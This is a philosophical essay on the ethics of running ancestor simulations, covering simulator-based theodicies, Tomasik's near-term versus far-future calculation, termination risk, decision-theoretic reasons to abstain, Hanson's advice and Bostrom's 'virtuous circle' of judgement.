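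Your own suffering is stronger evidence against kind simulators than suffering you only hear about. Kind simulators could make the famine victims on the news shadow people, who appear human but aren't conscious, and nobody watching would notice. That doesn't make it likely that you are the only conscious person in your world. Bostrom calculates that simulations of a single mind would have to outnumber complete ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them. But kind simulators might need to replace only the worst-off tenth of humanity with shadow people.

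Kind simulators could also skip people's worst pain and leave them with false memories of it. Facal objects to Bostrom's version of this idea because remembering something painful can itself hurt, and because it is hard to see why simulators would give us such memories. They might do it to keep the history accurate, but false memories can't explain pain that someone is feeling now.

### Blaming simulators instead of God

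Some philosophers think uncaring simulators could help solve the traditional problem of evil. Believers often explain murder and torture by saying God gave people free will and some misuse it, but this doesn't explain natural evils such as disease. In *Natural evil*, Dainton cites cancer, which kills around 80,000 children a year. Elephants have twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene and humans have only one, and he asks why an all-powerful God could not have protected children equally well.

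His answer, the simulation solution, is that God may not have designed our world. If programmers chose its settings, it contains childhood cancer because they made it that way, just as the designers of the *Grand Theft Auto* video games made them violent. The natural evils would then be moral evils, and God would be responsible only for allowing free beings to build simulations. Dainton first suggested this in *Innocence Lost*, where he added that the universe as a whole might contain proportionally much less pointless suffering than our part of it. If most people like us are simulated, that would require a great many happy posthumans to offset their suffering.

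*The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups the simulation solution with older theodicies that blame natural evil on demons or on the sins of the first humans. Dainton thinks his version is more plausible than demons because a simulation requires nothing supernatural, and science leaves little room for supernatural beings who cause earthquakes. Dustin Crummett, another philosopher whom Facal discusses, replies that demons might have corrupted the laws of nature, so that earthquakes now happen without further interference. But Crummett thinks a struggle between angels and demons would be unlikely to produce by accident the very precise laws that life seems to require. Simulators could have chosen those laws, and if they were indifferent, that would also explain why the world contains so much good as well as so much evil.

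In *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Johnson (2011) responds to believers who say they needn't explain natural evil because they already know that God exists, and so can be sure that God and natural evil are compatible. Johnson argues that even if they do know this, they must conclude that God did not design our universe and that it is most likely a computer simulation, which Johnson considers very unpalatable. Dainton agrees that many believers will dislike this conclusion at first, but thinks they might come to accept it if they find the other explanations of natural evil worse. Facal objects that these philosophers have explored only one side of the matter, and argues that because we are more certain that suffering exists than that we are simulated, we should also ask what suffering implies about the simulation hypothesis.

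The simulation solution works badly if we live in a faithful ancestor simulation. Simulators who copy their own past also copy the diseases and earthquakes their ancestors suffered. Even if those ancestors were simulated too, the first people to be copied were not, and they suffered natural evil that no simulator had made. The solution clears God of blame only if the simulators invented childhood cancer instead of copying it. Our history would then differ greatly from theirs, and their interest in their own past would not explain why they simulated us. Believers could appeal to aliens who simulate other possible civilizations, but they would also have to suppose that the aliens' own world was free of natural evil.

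God would also have allowed the simulators' choices to take effect. If the police stop a man from poisoning a reservoir, he has still chosen freely, and nobody thinks his freedom to carry out the choice would have been worth the deaths. A believer might answer that freedom means little if God always prevents the consequences. But a posthuman with a planet-sized computer could make billions of people suffer in less than a second, so her freedom to do so would have to be extraordinarily valuable to justify that suffering.

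People who want to run ancestor simulations cannot defend themselves with the argument that simulators, rather than God, are to blame for the disease and disaster in our world. That argument excuses God only if the simulators were wrong to make a world with so much suffering. If they did nothing wrong, God could have made the same world without doing wrong either, and there would be no need to blame simulators.

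## How to act if such simulations are common

Bostrom thinks we should go on much as before even if we are almost certainly simulated, because ordinary scientific study of our world is the best guide to how our simulators set it up. We can therefore still make plans and predictions for tomorrow. This is good advice for questions such as whether a bridge will hold, but it is less obviously right for choices that depend on how long our world will last or on how many copies of us are making the same choice.

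### Relieving suffering now or shaping the far future

Some people who want to do as much good as possible concentrate on the far future because it could contain vastly more people than the present. Brian Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that ancestor simulations weaken the case for this focus. He criticizes what he calls "far-future fanaticism", the view that short-term help hardly matters by comparison, except through its effects on the far future.

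Suppose a nurse can spend the next year either treating patients or campaigning for a policy that might slightly improve the far future. If she is simulated, her world will probably end long before then, so the campaign will achieve little. Treating her patients will make them feel better whether or not she is simulated. If a civilization runs a million simulations that include her and she chooses to treat patients, a million copies of her will do the same.

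Suppose the original civilization's future contains C life-years, and that it spends a share q of them on ancestor simulations that cost h life-years each. It then runs qC/h simulations, each with one copy of the nurse. If treating patients is worth b life-years in each simulation, the copies together produce bqC/h. If the campaign improves a fraction d of the far future, it produces dC, but only because the unsimulated nurse takes part in it. The value of the campaign divided by the value of treating patients is therefore

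dC / (bqC/h) = dh/(bq).

C cancels out because a larger future gives the campaign more to improve but also supports proportionally more simulations in which the nurse treats her patients. So we can't conclude from the future's size alone that the campaign is better.

Suppose C is 10³⁵, q is one in a million, and h is 5 × 10¹², which is Bostrom's 100 billion lives of 50 years each. Suppose also that treating patients is worth one life-year per copy, and that the campaign improves one part in 10²⁰ of the far future. The campaign is then worth 10¹⁵ life-years, and treating patients is worth 2 × 10¹⁶, or twenty times as much. Without the copies, treating patients would be worth only one life-year, far less than the campaign.

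These numbers are invented, and the result changes a great deal with some of them:

| Assumption | Campaign (life-years) | Treating patients (life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The future is 10¹⁵ times larger | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Simulations get one life-year in a billion | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| There is only a 1% chance that anyone runs them | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| The civilization runs a million simulations, however large its future | 10¹⁵ | 10⁶ |

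Tomasik's rough estimate favours the far future by ten million to one. Like the illustration, he supposes that simulations of periods like ours take up about a millionth of future experience, so his result differs because of how much influence he thinks we have. In the illustration, treating patients improves one part in 5 × 10¹² of each simulated history, which is 20 million times the proportion of the far future that the campaign improves. Tomasik assumes that our influence over the far future is only a thousand times weaker than our influence over the present. He includes a factor of ten because it is hard to know whether an action will help in the long run, and a factor of a hundred because later generations may undo it. He then counts each unit of far-future experience as 10,000 times as important as a present one, because some of it could be extraordinarily intense. The resulting factor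 of ten million is still far smaller than the 10³⁰ that he thinks a naive calculation might give.

#### Whether the nurse decides for her copies

This calculation counts the effects of all the nurse's copies as hers. She could instead think of herself as one person who doesn't know which copy she is. In the illustration, her chance of being the unsimulated nurse is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶. The campaign is worth 10¹⁵ life-years if she is and almost nothing if she isn't, so its expected value is about 0.05 life-years. Treating patients is worth one life-year whichever copy she is, so it is still about twenty times better. Tomasik shows that the two methods agree in general.

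The two methods stop agreeing once she doubts that anyone runs such simulations. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody does, and so about a 50% chance that she is unsimulated. If she counts only what she herself achieves, the campaign is worth about 5 × 10¹⁴ life-years and treating patients is still worth one life-year. If she counts what all her copies achieve, the campaign is worth 10¹⁵ life-years and treating patients is worth 10¹⁶. Tomasik uses the second method to answer critics who say that even a modest chance of being unsimulated makes the far future matter more than the present. His answer therefore works only for people who accept that they are, in effect, choosing for everyone who reasons exactly as they do.

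It also requires copies of the same person. Since separate runs of history soon contain different people, the nurse would appear only in simulations that started shortly before her birth, or that simulators steered towards producing her. Tomasik expects small differences between simulations, such as which neurons fire, to leave people's choices unchanged. That is plausible for two versions of the same woman, but not for two women with different parents. If the simulated helpers are all different people, Tomasik can still use the method that treats the nurse as one person among many, but he loses his answer to the critics.

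#### Other reasons for doubt

Tomasik's argument assumes that most simulations are short. He thinks this is likely because simulators can run many short simulations with the resources needed for one long one, and simulating a civilization that has planet-sized computers would probably take a planet-sized computer. He also points out that most programs and companies don't last long, though a few last for ages. If simulations had long futures, their inhabitants could usefully work on those futures.

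The assumed share of resources that simulators spend on periods like ours is harder to defend. People's own simulations are mostly games set in invented worlds, so they are weak evidence of what posthumans would run. Historians might also need only a fixed number of runs, in which case the value of treating patients would not depend on the size of the future, as in the table's last row. Tomasik replies that somebody will probably value accurate ancestor simulations for their own sake and keep running them. He guesses that their share would not fall below about one part in 10¹⁵ or 10²⁰. But at one part in 10¹⁵, the illustrative campaign is 50 million times better than treating patients.

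Some of the nurse's copies may also be in selective simulations where their patients are shadow people, so their work relieves no pain. Tomasik thinks the possibility of small simulations might justify giving slightly more weight to people near us, since simulators are more likely to have simulated them fully. If replication futility is correct and repeating an experience adds no value, a million identical recoveries are worth no more than one.

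A good deed could sometimes lead the simulators to run more simulations. Tomasik hopes to reduce wild animal suffering partly by having fewer wild animals, for example by replacing lawns with gravel. With fewer animals, each simulation would need less computing power. Suppose a simulation contains 10,000 years of animal experience for each year of human experience, and people in every simulation remove 90% of the animals. If the simulators use the freed computing power to run more simulations of the same kind, they will run almost ten times as many, and total animal suffering will fall by only about 0.1%. This would not happen if they needed only a fixed number of runs. The problem is also much smaller for the nurse, because the simulators still have to simulate the brain of a patient who is given morphine.

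Tomasik says his argument does not justify working only on short-term suffering. He thinks far-future work is probably still more valuable, and he favours a mixture of short-term work, far-future work and research into questions like this one. His argument does undermine any claim that the far future automatically takes priority because of its size. It also applies to harm, since a cruel decision would be repeated across many simulations just as a helpful one would.

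### Whether building our own could end our world

Bostrom thinks that if we built our own ancestor simulations, we would have to conclude that we are simulated. He adds that simulating a posthuman civilization might take too much computing power, in which case our simulators might end our world as we were about to become posthuman. If they are likely to do so, he writes, our best hope is that almost nobody runs ancestor simulations.

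Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, explains why simulators might stop a simulation whose inhabitants begin running simulations of their own. Programmers today usually stop a program that uses more and more computing power, as simulations within simulations would. The simulators could instead change the simulation, perhaps by making its computers fail or its people lose interest in the past. But if they wanted to know what caused the First World War, a simulation with altered psychology or physics would be of little use to them. Greene concludes that they might well prefer to stop the simulation and start another.

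Greene also argues that we can't escape the risk by building our simulations carefully. If we programmed ours to end just before the people inside built their own, that would be evidence that our simulators had done the same to us.

Nobody can quantify this risk, so Greene relies on a rule that scientists already follow, which is not to run an experiment that might destroy us unless the chance is exceedingly small. This rule would prohibit ancestor simulations. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider, a safety group concluded that its collisions posed no threat. Greene thinks that if the group had found even a 0.001% chance of disaster, only extreme benefits would have justified going ahead.

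But simulators have easier ways to deal with the extra computing. They could run our world more slowly without our noticing, although this would not help if they ran out of memory. They could also fill our simulations with shadow people, if convincing ones are possible, and show us a plausible history whenever we looked. This would leave our world undisturbed and spare the people we had meant to create. A small simulation would add little computing anyway. Simulating a plague town of 5,000 takes less than a millionth of the computing needed for the eight billion people outside it. So Greene's worry applies mainly to very large simulations, or to ones whose inhabitants build simulations too.

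The rule about dangerous experiments also gives no clear answer if refusing to run one is dangerous. Someone who agreed with White that a civilization may need realistic simulations to avoid destroying itself would have to compare the risk of extinction from running them with the risk from not running them. But a simulation meant to satisfy curiosity, such as one of fourteenth-century trade routes, isn't needed to prevent extinction, so even a small chance of termination would count heavily against it.

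Greene has a similar worry about testing whether we are simulated. The physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage suggested that high-energy cosmic rays might show traces of a grid on which simulators compute space. Greene compares looking for it to pulling the trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. Finding nothing would prove little, because a good simulation could hide the grid. Finding it could change history so much that the simulation became useless for research, and the simulators might end it. They seem less likely to do so if, as Bostrom suggests, they can edit the physicists' memories.

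#### Jenkins's deadline

Jenkins expects simulators to end a simulation when the technology for running such simulations first becomes widely available within it. He estimates that we will reach that point in 2050 and concludes that planning for anything later is futile.

In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Jenkins imagines that every simulation runs a million others, which each run a million more. After sixteen generations there would be 10⁹⁶ simulations, 10,000 times the number of bits the universe could store if all its particles formed one giant quantum computer. But that computer would have room for eleven generations if each simulation contained eight billion brains, which take up about 10²⁵ bits on Tipler's figure of 10¹⁵ bits per brain. Jenkins's arithmetic shows that simulators have to limit nesting at some point, but not that they have to stop it at the first level.

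Jenkins needs several other premises. We must be in a simulation, and its simulators must be ones who would stop it for this reason. The technology must also spread here by about 2050, although nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Even if all this is likely, it would have to be nearly certain to justify the word "futile". Someone who thinks the world has a 90% chance of ending in 2050 should value a plan for 2080 at about a tenth of what it would otherwise be worth. Even at a tenth of its value, a sea wall that saved a city would easily be worth building.

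Some simulators would also have a reason to keep a simulation running past the point when its inhabitants begin large simulations of their own. In a 2001 mailing-list thread, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that there was very little chance of any one simulation getting that far. Robert Bradbury replied that simulators might want to know how civilizations meet disaster when their technology advances rapidly, or why some give it up. They couldn't learn this if they stopped just beforehand. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?* would want reruns of history to go a little beyond our current point of development, to see how often civilizations like ours become posthuman or die out.

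### Whether abstaining would make us less likely to be simulated

If building ancestor simulations would be evidence that we are simulated, then deciding not to build them should be evidence that we aren't. It is less clear whether this gives us a reason to abstain.

Greene considers a simplified case. Margaret has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past. To prevent stacking, in which simulations run simulations of their own, the program ends any simulation whose Margaret decides to run it and lets the other Margarets live out a natural lifespan. No Margaret can tell whether she is the original. Greene assigns a value of 1 to seeing the results, −1 to being terminated and 0 to not running the program. If p is the probability that running the program would end her, running it is worth 1 − 2p on average, so she should run it only if p is below one half.

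Under evidential decision theory, she should evaluate each choice using the probabilities she would have if she learned she had made it. If she runs the program, she probably does so for reasons the original Margaret shared. The original would then have run it too, and millions of simulated Margarets would face this choice. So p is close to 1, and she should abstain.

Under causal decision theory, only the effects of Margaret's choice matter. Nothing she does now can change whether she is simulated, so she uses her current p. But p depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to run the program, she is almost certainly simulated and should not run it. If she expects to abstain, for reasons the original shares, she can conclude that there are no simulated Margarets. The program then looks safe, so she has a reason to run it. Some causal decision theorists think there is no stable answer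 in cases like this. Greene thinks that running the program is intuitively irrational, especially with realistic stakes. If termination is a thousand times as bad as seeing the results is good, Margaret should run the program only if p is below about one in a thousand.

Margaret's choice is strong evidence because the simulated Margarets think almost exactly as she does. A civilization's choice is weaker evidence of what other civilizations do. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that every mature civilization abstains and a 50% chance that only half do, with the other half running enough simulations to make us almost certainly simulated. On Kipping's method, we should then be about 50% confident that we are simulated. If humanity abstains, universal abstention becomes twice as likely as the alternative, and our confidence falls to about 33%. If humanity builds simulations, that rules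 out universal abstention, and our confidence rises to almost 100%.

A causal decision theorist can accept these figures and still deny that they give us a reason to abstain. Suppose a gene makes people fond of sunbathing and also causes a disease unrelated to the sun. A man who finds that he prefers to stay indoors has good news about his health, but someone who likes sunbathing would not change his genes by staying indoors. Likewise, whether we are simulated was settled before we made any decision about simulations. An evidential decision theorist does see a reason to abstain, because abstaining would be good news about whether we are simulated.

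Tomasik relies on a third view when the nurse counts what all her copies achieve. If two people carry out the same reasoning, they will make the same decision, so each can treat the choice as settling both. On this view, Margaret's refusal ensures that there are no simulated Margarets. Humanity's refusal could similarly settle the choice only for simulators who reason very much as we do. It would not settle what aliens decided, or what a lone enthusiast who ignored the arguments decided.

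The forum post *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* applies the same idea to resurrection. If people can make it less likely that they are simulated by abstaining, then people who build simulations with heavenly afterlives might "in some sense" cause such a heaven to exist for themselves and their dead relatives. According to the post, even those who reject this reasoning should take some notice, because if enough people find it compelling, some of them will build such simulations, which makes it likelier that we are in one. A causal decision theorist can accept this as ordinary evidence. But on the causal view, people who built a painful history to obtain a heaven for themselves would be making others suffer for a benefit that their choice does nothing to bring about.

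The moral reason for abstaining doesn't depend on any of this. Not simulating the plague spares the people who would have caught it, and that is a reason to abstain under every decision theory.

### Living to please the simulators

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, asks what we should do if we simply want what people usually want, such as a long life, little pain, influence and the good opinion of others. He guesses at the simulators' motives from the reasons people have for making simulations today, and thinks that perhaps the vast majority will be for entertainment. Each piece of his advice depends on a different guess:

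| Advice | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Live more for today | Most simulations end before history does |
| Worry less about people far away | Many of them are shadow people |
| Be entertaining | Simulators keep the people and worlds they enjoy watching |
| Keep famous people happy and interested in you | Simulators like to play famous people, and leave when they are bored |
| Take part in pivotal events and try to prolong them | Simulators choose turning points and stop soon afterwards |
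| Make the world look likely to become rich | Simulators prefer worlds that resemble their own past |
| Live a praiseworthy life | Simulators reward and punish people by standards we can guess |

Hanson's main example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, built so that one guest from the future can attend. The simulation might last a single night and contain only the people in the building and a few passers-by. If the visitor went for a walk, the machine might erase everyone at the party and create people for the next street. A simulated guest who knew this would try to keep the visitor at the party. She would also see less point in saving for retirement or sending money to Ethiopia, since she would never retire and the simulation would not include Ethiopia.

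But Hanson acknowledges that we don't know whether we are at such a party. He argues that we can still draw conclusions if the various possible simulations tend to push our decisions in the same direction, but often they don't. A simulator who likes drama might reward a scandal that a moral judge would punish, and a historian might care only that we behave as we would have done anyway. Dainton doubts that anyone could follow all of Hanson's advice at once, and says that even trying might make a person so obnoxious that it hastened her end. He adds that knowing the probability that we are simulated doesn't help us plan our lives unless we also know what kind of simulation we are in and what the simulators want. He recommends carrying on much as we otherwise would.

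Hanson's advice to care less about others conflicts with Tomasik's argument, although both start from the chance that we are simulated. Hanson is thinking of small simulations, where a stranger's hunger may be only an appearance, while Tomasik is thinking of large ones, where the stranger is real and every copy of the helper can feed her. Someone who doesn't know which kind she lives in risks wasting some money if she helps a stranger who isn't real, but if she ignores a real one, that person goes hungry. She should therefore help unless she is nearly certain that the stranger isn't real.

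Hanson suggests that martyrdom might be good for you if it made your story so compelling that other simulators wanted to run it too. But each new run would contain another execution, and everyone else who suffered in the story would suffer again. A person who cared about them would have a reason to make their own life less interesting to simulators.

### Judgement from the level above

If simulated people can run simulations, there may be many levels of simulation. Simulators could reward or punish the people they simulate, perhaps by moral standards, and could give them an afterlife. Bostrom points out that nobody could be sure of living at the original level. Even the people who do live there would have a reason to behave well, because they couldn't rule out being judged. Knowing that they had this reason would strengthen everyone else's reason, which would strengthen theirs in turn, in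 what Bostrom calls a "truly virtuous circle". He thinks the result might be a kind of universal ethical imperative, which it would be in everybody's interest to obey.

If such simulations are common, a historian about to release the plague in a simulated Siena would have to consider that her own simulators may be watching how she treats people in her power. If they judge her by what she does to the Sienese, she has a selfish reason to send grain and medicine instead. That reason could influence even simulators who don't care about the people they create.

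But Bostrom's circle works only if simulators expect their own simulators to value kindness. If most simulators are indifferent to suffering, as Turchin and colleagues suspect, the historian's simulators probably won't punish her for the plague. They might even prefer her to let it run, because their research would be more accurate if she behaved as historians normally do. The circle would then give everyone a reason to please the simulators above them, whatever those simulators wanted. It also wouldn't stop a simulator who was sure, rightly or wrongly, that nobody was above her.

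The judges would have to consider their own judges too. If they punished the historian by making her catch the plague, they would do to a conscious person what they condemned her for. To pass the same test, they could pause her simulation, move the Sienese somewhere safe and explain to her what she had done.
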